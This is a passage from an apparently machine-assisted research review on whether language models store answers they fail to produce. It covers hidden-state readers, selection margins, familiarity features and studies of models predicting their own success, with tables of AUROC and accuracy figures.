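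This figure needs a baseline too, because a model may be confident that a poet with a Russian name was Russian whether or not it has stored anything about them. If the guesser's confidence separated the same answers with an AUROC of 0.68, the model's own confidence would add very little. The test for stored answers should also not depend on the attribute being tested. If a definition strongly suggests one word, a model is likely to guess the first letter and also to produce the word when given that letter, even if it is inferring both from the definition.

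In the closest existing result, Ellinger and Groh found that their trained models were more likely to give a coarser answer when the original model had been less confident in its first answer. This held for all four models on all three question sets used to test generalisation. The result shows that training can connect confidence to the level of detail, but it does not show whether a model is more confident about an attribute when the full answer is stored. Such confidence may also be misleading, since people in a tip-of-the-tongue state can feel much surer of a first letter without being more accurate.

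Researchers have so far run only parts of the full test, and on different material. Xia and colleagues asked models about attributes after they failed to answer, but reported accuracy only for words the models could produce. Ellinger and Groh measured how often models' wrong dates and places were correct at a coarser level, and used generic answers as a baseline for other kinds of questions. None of these studies measured attribute accuracy on failed questions against a baseline that used both the question and the wrong answer, or tested whether confidence in an attribute separates stored from unstored answers.

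A first version might need little new data, because Xia and colleagues asked the models the attribute questions about every word. Their English failures include 1,779 cases in which the model recognised the word in the multiple-choice test and 159 in which it did not. If first-letter guesses were right 30% of the time in the first group and 12% in the second, the difference would be easy to detect. It would still be a rough test of whether the models had stored a word, because the recognised words may have had more revealing definitions. The models may also have stored many of the unrecognised words, since they produced about half of them when given the first letter.

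## What internal states hold when the answer is wrong

Researchers with access to a model's hidden states can look there for the correct answer when the model gives a wrong one, instead of asking the model about it. Ruscio and Thompson's *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a different paper from the first-token cue study of the same name, distinguishes between answers that are readable inside the model and answers the model writes. An answer is readable if its first token can be identified from the middle layers, but the model writes it only if the final layer ranks that token above all others.

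Ruscio and Thompson tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions such as who wrote a book or where someone was born. They put three worked examples before each question, which got the models to begin with the answer. For 358 to 426 of the questions, depending on the model, the first token of the correct answer was not the model's top prediction.

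### Three readers and a control

The logit lens is the simplest of the three readers. A model turns its final hidden state into a score for every token, and the logit lens applies the same step to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Because middle layers may encode information differently, a "tuned" reader first translates the earlier state into the form it would have at the final layer. The third reader is a probe trained on other questions to distinguish the first token of the right answer from other candidates.

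A question about a birthplace may raise a probe's scores for all cities, so a high score for the right city is weak evidence that the model holds the answer. Ruscio and Thompson therefore counted an answer as readable only if its first token scored higher than the first tokens of up to eight answers to other questions of the same type. As a control, they trained another probe in the same way but marked a random candidate as the right one. With eight wrong candidates, guessing would succeed one time in nine, or 11%. For four of the models, the table shows the percentage of failures in which the right token was readable.

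| Model | Logit lens | Tuned reader | Trained probe | Probe with random labels | All three readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.2 | 38.5 | 28.1 | 13.9 | 10.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.0 | 42.5 | 30.2 | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8 | 40.2 | 29.3 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5 | 41.7 | 30.6 | 10.0 | 16.0 |

Across all eight models, each reader found the right token in 23–43% of failures. The trained probe beat the control by 14–21 percentage points in every model, so the training method alone does not explain the result. Five newer Qwen3 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, gave similar figures.

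The readers agreed much less on which failures were readable. All three identified the right token in only 10–16% of failures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 13.4%, compared with about 5% if the readers had the same success rates but were independent. The overlap is more than coincidence, but researchers using different readers would get different lists of readable answers.

An answer may be readable even if the model never stored it, since "Warsaw" could outscore "Chicago" just because it suits a Polish name. The probe trained on random labels does not rule this out, because it could not learn from them which answers suit which questions. Ruscio and Thompson avoid the problem by defining readability relative to a particular reader and making no claim about what the model believes or knows.

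### The selection margin

To explain why a readable answer loses, Ruscio and Thompson compare it with its strongest rival at the final layer. The score that a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities is called a logit. The selection margin is the difference between two logits:

margin = logit of the right token − logit of its strongest rival

If the right token has a logit of 9 and its rival has 10, the margin is −1. The rival is about 2.7 (e^1) times as probable, and greedy decoding will choose it.

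Some tokens have an advantage before the details of a question come into play. To measure this, the researchers averaged the final hidden states over all 500 questions and calculated the logits that this average state would produce. These are the baseline. Whatever a particular question adds to or subtracts from the baseline is the context term, so the margin is a sum of two differences:

margin = (baseline of right token − baseline of rival) + (context of right token − context of rival)

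Suppose the right token has a baseline of 5 and its rival has 7, and the question adds 4 to the right token and 3 to the rival. The right token's margin is then −2 + 1 = −1. The question favours the right answer, but by too little to overcome the rival's higher baseline.

The baseline favoured the rival in 67–82% of failures, by an average of 1.1 to 2.0 logits depending on the model. Tokens that are common in ordinary text tended to have higher baselines, with a correlation of about 0.5. But the baseline would favour the rival to some extent whatever caused the errors, because the rival is by definition the token that won, and tokens with high baselines win more often. These figures therefore don't establish that models give the wrong answer because it is the more common word. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the part of the final state associated with word frequency, they recovered the right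 token in only 1.7–5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5–2.1% for a random change of the same size.

### Raising the right answer's support

Ruscio and Thompson define a token's support as how far the final hidden state points in the direction associated with that token. The part of the token's logit that varies from question to question depends on this support. For each failure, they edited the final state to raise the right token's support to the level typical of correct answers. This made the right token the model's top prediction in 83–92% of failures, compared with at most 0.6% for a random change of the same size. Setting the rival token's support to the level typical of correct answers fixed only 3–8%. Within the Qwen3 family, smaller models were harder to correct. Raising the right token's support fixed 47% of failures at 0.6 billion parameters and 85% at 14 billion.

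When the edit failed, the rival token was usually too far ahead. If the right token has a logit of 8, its rival has 13, and the edit raises the right token to 12, the rival still wins. The researchers could calculate in advance whether this would happen, allowing for the edit's side effect on the rival. In each of the eight original models, every answer they predicted would stay wrong did so, and at most four of the others stayed wrong.

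These results are weak evidence that the models had stored the answers, because the researcher supplies the right token in the edit, and pushing the state far enough towards almost any token should make the model write it. The edit also worked on failures where the answer was not readable. When Ruscio and Thompson paired readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 7–16 percentage points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. So even when an answer is readable in the middle layers, the model was not about to write it.

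Differences between prompt formats give better evidence of availability. For 18 to 45 questions per model, Ruscio and Thompson found one prompt that led to the right answer and another that led to a wrong first token, though both asked for the same fact and differed only in formatting and instruction. Copying the hidden state from three-quarters of the way through the successful run into the failing one recovered the right first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the state came from a different question. The answers were therefore available, and something specific to the fact was stronger in one run than in the other. However, these cases were few and selected, and some may have been near ties that any change in layout could reverse.

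### Why most full answers stay wrong

Recovering the first token usually did not lead to the right answer. When Ruscio and Thompson applied the edit during generation, 83–93% of the previously failed answers began with the right token, but only 31–38% were correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 84.6% and 38.0%.

The edit changes only one step, so when the model computes new hidden states for the second token, its only added help is the token it has already written. If several names begin with that token, the model may complete the wrong one. This happened in some cases. In others, the continuation was wrong even though no other answer of that type in the dataset began with the same token. In the first-token cue study, starting with the right token likewise corrected fewer than half of each model's errors. The two studies used different questions, but both suggest that a model can often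 be made to start a correct answer that it cannot finish.

The current version of this work is the one to cite, because the earlier one mistakenly normalised the final hidden state twice, which distorted the logits. In Qwen2.5-3B, the top token read from the distorted state matched the model's actual first choice only 16% of the time, and raising the right answer's support seemed to have almost no effect. In the corrected study, which also changed the prompts and the set of failures, raising that support recovered 90.7% of the failures. Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn their claim that some models fail mainly because the right answer has weak support and others because a rival answer has strong support. The corrected results come from a single set of questions and fairly small models.

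### Committing to the wrong answer

Comparing single tokens can understate the probability a model gives to an answer with several names, so Yeom and colleagues add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin it. In one case, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.24, "St" 0.12 and the start of another accepted name 0.13, for a total of about 0.49. But the most probable single token was "Mos", the start of "Moscow", at 0.31, so greedy decoding chose it.

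Across nine chat models, tokens that could begin the right answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2 in 16–47% of errors. The share rose with size in both the Qwen and Llama families. Out of 3,000 questions, Llama 3.2 1B made 401 such errors and Llama 3.1 70B made 780, even though the larger model made far fewer errors overall, so the share did not rise only because other kinds of error became rarer. But most of these answers went wrong only after an acceptable first token, as when a model answered "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". The clearer cases, in which the model produced a different first token, made up only 3–10% of all errors.

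Yeom and colleagues compared the clearer cases with correct answers that had passed the same threshold of 0.2. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most probable single form of the right answer averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. They conclude that success depends on how concentrated the probability is, rather than on how much of it the right answer has. The comparison does not support such a sharp contrast, because the correct answers also had more total probability. The wrong token averaged 0.44 in the failures, which leaves an average of at most 0.56 for all forms of the right answer combined, less than the 0.78 for a single form in the correct answers.

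The comparison of chat models with base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, is more convincing. In the clearer cases, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest Qwen chat model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of similar sizes. Instruction tuning seems to make larger models put more probability on whichever answer they rank first. In the large chat models, the right answer's probability was no longer split among several names, and a single wrong answer had a higher probability. A model can therefore be highly confident in a wrong answer while still giving the right one substantial probability.

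A model can also settle on a wrong answer before it starts writing it. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) measured which of a fixed set of answers a model favoured at each point before it answered. Sometimes the preference settled early on a wrong answer. A stable internal preference can help predict what the model will say, but it does not show that the answer is true.

### Name information when naming fails

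Naming an object from its description is closer to the human tip-of-the-tongue experiments than answering questions from PopQA is. *Before the Word*, by Cárdenas Piepereit, gave three small models descriptions of 200 objects, each followed by "This object is called". It compared the model's hidden state at that point with its states after reading the right name and ten others of similar length and familiarity. The right name scored 1 if its state was the most similar, 1/2 if it came second, and so on. Random ranking would average 0.27. At the best layer, the average was 0.76 for Qwen2-0.5B, 0.90 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 0.91 for Phi-3-mini.

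Cárdenas Piepereit then tested whether these states could make a model produce the name. Copying the hidden states for a whole description into a prompt without one made the right name much more probable, but this is nearly the same as giving the model the description. Copying only the last state, from halfway through the network, had little effect and worked no better than copying the state for a closely related object. It worked clearly better in all three models only at about three-quarters depth. Inserting the state into a new prompt and letting the model put it into words performed close to chance.

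The models failed to name 33 to 65 of the objects but could still pick out the right description when given the name. Cárdenas Piepereit matched as many of these failures as possible with similar objects that the model had named, giving 15 pairs for Qwen2, 30 for SmolLM2 and 34 for Phi-3-mini. The similarity scores did not differ significantly between failures and successes. In all three models, copying the description's states raised the name's probability less for the failures, by a factor of roughly 5 to 12. Cárdenas Piepereit describes name information in the failures as reduced but not absent.

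The main test asked whether a model that cannot name an object still has as consistent a representation of its description. For each object, Cárdenas Piepereit checked how reliably the state for the description could be matched with the state for a paraphrase of it. The results were mixed:

- Phi-3-mini did about as well on objects it failed to name as on those it named (0.87 and 0.83).
- SmolLM2 did worse on the failures (0.78 and 0.93), but the difference did not hold up in every check.
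- Qwen2 had too few pairs for a conclusion.

The transmission-deficit model of human recall failures would predict the Phi-3-mini pattern, in which the meaning is intact and only the form is missing. Results from one small model are not enough to show that language models fail in the same way. The study also did not test whether the model's internal states contained the missing name's first letter or number of syllables.

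### Whether the model uses what a reader finds

A probe can find information that has no effect on what the model does. If hidden states record whether a question contains a comma, a probe can learn to detect commas even if no later layer uses that information. Similarly, a probe could read an answer from the hidden states that the model never uses. Researchers can check that a probe has found a real pattern by comparing it with a probe trained on random labels, but they can only show that the pattern affects the output by changing the hidden states.

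Ruscio and Thompson made such a change in readable failures. They found the layer where the right token was most strongly readable with the logit lens, and removed the part of the state that pointed towards that token. The final margin fell by 1.4–3.5 logits in the eight original models and by 1.6–3.8 in the Qwen3 models, while removing a random direction made almost no difference. The Qwen3 result is safer because the researchers still have to check how they matched questions to layers in the older runs.

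So the readable information did contribute to the right token's final logit. But some of that contribution is automatic, because each layer adds its output to the state it receives. Information in a middle layer that points towards a token can carry through to the end and raise that token's logit, even if no later layer responds to it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that later layers treat the readable token as a candidate answer. It also provides no evidence about readable information that the logit lens misses.

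In practice, these methods also depend on someone supplying the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson need it to know which token to look for, and Yeom and colleagues need a list of its accepted names. Their methods can help explain an error that someone has already identified. The probe that Gekhman and colleagues used can rank candidate answers without any indication of which one is right, but someone still has to include the right answer among them.

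### Features that mark a name as familiar

Some of a model's internal signals can be read without its answer. People's feeling of knowing depends partly on how familiar a question is, and models have an internal counterpart. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found this counterpart using sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

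Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same features did this for all four types of name. For example, one feature responded to both "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", while another responded to the invented names "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine". The distinction was clearest in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, before the model had begun to answer.

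These features affect what the model does. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model made it decline to answer nearly every question, and removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature could make it invent facts about Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The features seem to work partly through attention, which moves information from one position in the text to another. The unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name in the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about it. Anthropic described a refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that works in a similar way, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates it in more technical detail.

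Ferrando and colleagues counted names as known based on what the model got right, so their results cannot separate familiarity with a name from knowledge of the facts. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the two separately in four Polish models. Brzezinka asked each model to describe famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, and measured how concentrated its activity was in a few neurons before it wrote anything. This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of at least 0.95 in every model, and famous names from obscure real ones just as well.

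Accuracy was very different. The table shows how many of 42 famous athletes each model described correctly in all five attempts.

| Model size | Strict grading | Lenient grading |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 19 | 33 |

The smallest model distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, yet under strict grading there was no famous athlete it described correctly every time. Among famous athletes, no internal measure consistently separated right answers from wrong ones. The models also made little use of the distinction between famous and invented names when deciding whether to answer. In 2,520 responses about athletes, most of them obscure or invented, they declined twice and hedged once.

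Familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether recall will fail. A model reads from left to right, so if the name comes first in the question, the model's hidden state at the end of the name is the same whether the question goes on to ask for a birthplace it has stored or a birthday it has not. Reder and Ritter's multiplication experiment showed something similar in people.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked at the point after the model has read the whole question and just before it answers. A feature there separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it was active on passages about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. The feature can reflect the particular question, but the researchers did not test whether it separates errors where the model has stored the correct answer from errors where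 it has not.

### When wrong answers look like knowledge

Retrieving the wrong information can also look the same as retrieving the right information. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in text. A model can use this association to say correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, or to say wrongly that he was born there.

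To find errors of this sort, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the name in the question and measured how much its prediction changed. If the prediction changed more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error associated, because it depended on what the model had learned about the name. They called the rest unassociated. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones on 12,293 questions.

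The researchers then tested how well different signals separate each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3 8B.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the name's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

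Every signal was good at detecting unassociated errors and much worse at detecting associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored associations, rather than whether its answer is true. Similarly, after training to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, the model declined 82% of new questions of that type, 28% of those that led to associated errors, and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly.

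The contrast is partly a product of how the researchers sorted the errors. They chose associated errors for their resemblance to correct answers on one internal measure, so it isn't surprising that the two also looked similar on other internal measures. Changing the hidden states directly, without blocking attention, also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways, which is more independent support. The best probe still reached 0.69, so the hidden states contain some information about whether an answer is right.

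Associated errors are more common for well-known subjects. They made up 1% of all answers about the least popular third of subjects and 14% of those about the most popular third, where they accounted for nearly three in ten errors. Fame alone does not explain why a model picks a particular wrong answer. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between candidates in questions about scientists made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. The paper attributes the errors to specific associations, such as one between a scientist and an institution or award, that override the deciding detail in the question.

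Koriat's accessibility model describes the same problem in people. A strong recall signal behind the answer "Chicago" could mean that the language model has stored Honolulu as Obama's birthplace but recalled Chicago instead, or that it has learned only Obama's link to Chicago. Cheang and colleagues did not test whether the model had stored the right answer in each case where it gave a wrong one. Researchers could check by running Calderon and colleagues' passage-completion test on each associated error.

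## How well models predict whether they can answer

Reading a model's hidden states requires access to its internals, and many of the methods also require the right answer. Asking the model whether it knows the answer requires neither. Several recent studies do this, and two of them call the result a feeling of knowing. But they mostly measure how well a model predicts whether it will answer correctly, whereas Hart tested whether people who had failed to recall an answer could predict whether they would recognise it.

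### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studies two kinds of judgment in Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. P(True) is the probability a model gives to a particular answer being correct. To measure it, the researchers show the model a question and one of its own earlier answers, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read off the probability of "true". P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that it will answer correctly.

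Models could give a useful P(True) without special training, but it was well calibrated only when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, it was usually close to 0.5. P(True) also improved when the model saw five of its answers before judging one of them. In the researchers' example, the model judges whether James Monroe was the third US president after seeing that two of its five answers were Thomas Jefferson. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than answers overall, and the gap was larger for larger models.

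P(IK) required training. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data, so the best prediction for that question was 67%. They then added a small output layer to the model and trained both to predict the label.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and separated questions it could answer from those it could not, with an AUROC of 0.864. The table shows how well this carried over to other tasks and how much broader training helped.

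| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | AUROC, trained on trivia, arithmetic, stories and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Neither version of the model was trained on the maths word problems. The version trained only on trivia could somewhat rank questions in every task by how likely it was to answer them correctly, but its calibration carried over poorly to other tasks. On the story task, it gave low scores to nearly every question.

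P(IK) also depended on information in the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%, although Kadavath and colleagues had never trained the model to predict P(IK) on questions with sources. P(IK) therefore predicts whether the model will answer correctly by any means, including reading and guessing. A model asked to name any composite number from 1 to 100 would be right about three times in four if it picked at random, so its P(IK) should be high regardless of what knowledge it has stored.

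Some of the score may reflect how hard a question is for models in general. The researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them got right. Each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions it had got right, but only by about 6 percentage points.

### A normalised yes-or-no score

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, use a simpler score that needs no extra output layer. They ask a model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and calculate:

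J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, J is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of any probability the model gives to other words. The researchers then check whether the model's greedy answer to the question is right.

They tested seven models on trivia before and after teaching them new facts by ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers.

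| Model | Accuracy before | AUROC of J before | AUROC of J after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% | 0.519 | 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.529 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 0.739 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 0.724 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% | 0.762 | 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 0.672 | 0.634 |

The two smallest Qwen models could barely predict which questions they would get right, and the largest did best. Llama 3.1 8B answered the most questions correctly but had a lower AUROC than a Qwen model less than half its size, so size and accuracy do not fully explain how well a model predicts its own success.

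A model can have a good AUROC and still give an unreliable yes or no. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest AUROC, but it favoured "yes" on 62% of the questions it got wrong. The 3-billion-parameter model had the opposite bias, favouring "no" on 68% of the questions it got right and "yes" on only 8% of those it got wrong.

Fine-tuning raised accuracy in all seven models, by 2 to 12 points, but AUROC fell in six of them. Several of the drops may be due to chance, and the smallest models' AUROC was already low. In a separate run, however, AUROC again fell in every Qwen model except the 14-billion-parameter one, and the 7-billion-parameter model's drop was much larger than before, from 0.735 to 0.592. Fu and colleagues conclude that teaching a model new facts does not automatically update its judgment of what it can answer.

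### Where the judgment appears in the network

To find where the model forms this judgment, the researchers disrupted its representation of the question's subject, then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time to see which layer recovered the yes-or-no judgment. Restoration worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network in Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the best layer was 20 or 21 of 28 across six versions of the prompt.

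In a previous study of GPT models, Meng and colleagues found that information about facts peaks earlier, around one-third of the way through the model. The two peaks therefore come from different experiments on different models. Fu and colleagues also found that training Qwen2.5-7B on facts mostly changed its early and middle layers, while training it on judgments mostly changed its late ones.

They take this as a sign that judging whether an answer is known is distinct from recalling it. But the late peak might partly reflect the choice between "yes" and "no", which the model has to make just before it writes one of them. The peak stayed in place when the model had to reply with a number or letter, so it isn't specific to the word "yes", but it could still partly reflect choosing a reply. The order of recall and judgment also doesn't settle whether models monitor their knowledge directly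 or infer it, a question psychologists dispute about people. A judgment formed after the model retrieves facts could depend on whether the right answer is stored or on whatever the model happened to retrieve.

### Retraining the judgment after new facts

Fu and colleagues propose a repair with three stages:

1. The model learns new facts from its own answers. If it writes that the author of *Pride and Prejudice* was Charlotte Brontë, the researchers replace the name with Jane Austen, leave the rest of the answer alone, and train only on the name. This is meant to disturb the model less than ordinary fine-tuning does.
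2. A separate set of added weights learns the judgment. The researchers save copies of the model at several points during the first stage, record which questions each copy answers correctly, and train the new weights to predict this for every copy. The same question can change from "no" to "yes" along the way, so the weights cannot simply memorise a label for it.
3. The model learns by reinforcement to reason briefly, say whether it can answer, and then either answer or explain why it can't. The largest reward is for saying yes and being right, and the largest penalty is for saying yes to a question it cannot answer and getting it wrong.

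The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 trivia questions that were not part of the training.

| | Accuracy | AUROC of J | "Yes" when wrong | "No" when right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 0.688 | 68.3% | 12.2% |
| After stage 1 | 67.9% | 0.603 | 60.1% | 28.3% |
| After stage 2 | 69.9% | 0.770 | 47.8% | 18.7% |
| After stage 3 | 69.2% | 0.809 | 43.2% | 18.4% |

Even the gentler way of teaching facts made the model worse at judging whether it could answer, but training that judgment separately more than made up for the loss. Ordinary fine-tuning hurt it more, lowering accuracy on these questions to 54.6% and AUROC to 0.519, though three further runs with somewhat different settings averaged an AUROC of 0.627. Even after the separate training, the model still said it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong.

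An existing method, EliCal, reached an AUROC of 0.810 on the original model, about the same as the full repair, but it lowered accuracy to 62.2%. The repair is therefore most useful for a model whose knowledge keeps changing. When the researchers taught the model three batches of facts in turn, AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 if the judgment was trained only after the first batch, but stayed close to 0.80 if it was retrained after every batch.

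### What raises the score

In Koriat's model, people judge whether they know something by how much comes to mind. Fu and colleagues tested a similar idea by showing a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B increasing amounts of its own reasoning on 440 maths problems. The model's AUROC for predicting a correct solution rose from 0.60 with the question alone to 0.67 with half the reasoning and 0.91 with all of it. But complete reasoning normally contains a solution, so the last judgment is closer to P(True) than to a judgment made without an answer.

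Koriat's model also predicts that wrong information will strengthen the feeling, and two other experiments test this more directly. In one, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which every answer was wrong. J averaged 0.41 when the most common wrong answer made up about a fifth of the samples or less, and 0.81 when it made up more than four-fifths. The overall correlation was modest, at 0.24, and the highest group had only 31 questions.

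In the other experiment, the researchers put short pieces of text before 1,460 questions, leaving out any that contained the right answer.

| Text before the question | Average J | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 40.8% |
| Unrelated words | 0.18 | 42.4% |
| True related sentences | 0.68 | 51.0% |
| False related sentences | 0.77 | 39.7% |

False sentences on the right topic raised the score more than true ones did, even though accuracy fell slightly. Unrelated words sharply lowered the score without making the answers worse.

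These results resemble people's misplaced confidence about the first Roman emperor. The researchers had trained the model to make this judgment, so the original model might not have the same sensitivity. The results show that a high score after a failure may reflect a strong wrong answer rather than a stored right one. The researchers did not test whether the model had stored the right answers to the 1,149 questions.

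### Scores before and after an attempt

J comes from token probabilities, while other studies ask a model to write a number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the two do not measure the same thing. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for two scores from 0 to 1 on each problem. Before the attempt, the model gave its gut feeling about whether it knew how to solve the problem, without doing any of the work. Afterwards, it rated its confidence in its answer. The problems tested reasoning in text, code and images, so a low score could mean that a problem looked difficult rather than that the model lacked a fact.

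The table gives results for five of the models. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.818 | 0.737 | 0.465 | 0.528 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.764 | 0.873 | 0.495 | 0.408 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.718 | 0.756 | 0.165 | 0.298 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.661 | 0.762 | 0.158 | 0.171 |
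| Gemma 4 | 0.534 | 0.655 | 0.466 | 0.518 |

Most of these models could rank problems fairly well by how likely they were to solve them, before attempting them, but several gave numbers far from their actual success rates. With 100 problems per model, each AUROC is uncertain by about ±0.1, so small differences between models mean little. The calibration errors are easier to fix. When Cao and colleagues trained a small classifier to turn GPT-OSS's two scores into a probability of success, its calibration error fell to 0.056.

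They then used such a classifier to control Claude Sonnet 4.6. After each attempt, the classifier used the two scores to either accept the answer or trigger another attempt, up to a maximum of four. A new attempt could draw on the earlier answers and the model's stated doubts about them, but not on the earlier reasoning. If there were several attempts, a separate step chose one. Accuracy on 1,859 problems rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts. Always making four independent attempts and choosing among them gave 53.7%.

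This does not show how much the scores contributed, because the method also changed how the model retried. The most relevant control made the same number of retries but assigned them at random. On a sample of 100 problems, accuracy was 45.7% with this control, 47.0% with the full method, and 44.0% with a single attempt. The 95% interval for the full method ran from 37% to 57%, so the sample was too small to show whether the scores helped. On the full set, the gains came where one would expect, on problems where the model had little confidence in its first answer. Accuracy on those problems rose from 16% to 42%, but it fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, where the model had high confidence.

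### Differences between model families

A model can give scores that help predict which questions it will get right, yet fail to use them when deciding which to answer. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest AUROC before an attempt in the table above. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) let the same model skip questions on a set of hard tasks. Its accuracy was 52.4% when it had to answer everything, and 53.2% on the questions it chose to answer after considering its confidence, its ability and the effort required. Its ratings before answering helped predict which questions it would get right, but it rarely skipped any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 28.2% to 41.5% under the same conditions.

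*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) found similar differences with another method. It gave 20 models 524 questions on subjects ranging from attention to social reasoning. On most questions, the model answered and then chose to keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure is the percentage of wrong answers a model withdrew minus the percentage of right answers it withdrew. A model that withdrew 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones would score 40 points.

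Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 39.4 points and GPT-5.4 scored 27.9, averaged over five sets of questions. Four Gemini models, including 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro, kept nearly all their answers and scored about zero. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers, but almost all of them were right on four of the five sets, so its withdrawals were a poor sign of ignorance.

The effect of model size also varied between families. On the questions designed to test self-monitoring, the score rose with size in GPT-5.4 (17.1, 22.4 and 27.7 points), fell in Qwen (30.1, 21.8 and 11.2) and stayed about the same in Gemma (18.3, 18.3 and 16.7). This is weak evidence of a trend in any one family, because each had only three sizes and Cacioli asked each of the 90 questions once. If a model got 18 of them wrong and withdrew 30% of those answers, the margin of error on that percentage alone would be about 21 points. The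 largest Qwen model was also a coding model, so it differed from the other two in more than size.

Cacioli reports a correlation of only 0.16 between the rankings for accuracy and for this measure. This suggests that they are nearly unrelated, although the paper describes them as largely inverted. A companion study of four open-weight models, *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), found that the distribution of confidence also differs between models. In two models, confidence varied more among right answers than among wrong ones, and in another it varied less.

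In another part of the test, models chose whether to answer directly for full credit if right, ask for a hint and earn half credit, or decline and earn a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 answered directly 98.6% of the time, which Cacioli interprets as monitoring without regulation. But answering directly is the best choice whenever a model is more than 50% likely to be right. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit, so the questions were easy enough that even a model that could perfectly predict its own errors would seldom ask for a hint.

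*Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), concludes that models predict their own success only somewhat better than chance, and that reasoning models do no better than others. The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2026, so the results may not hold for later ones.

### Predicting success and predicting recognition

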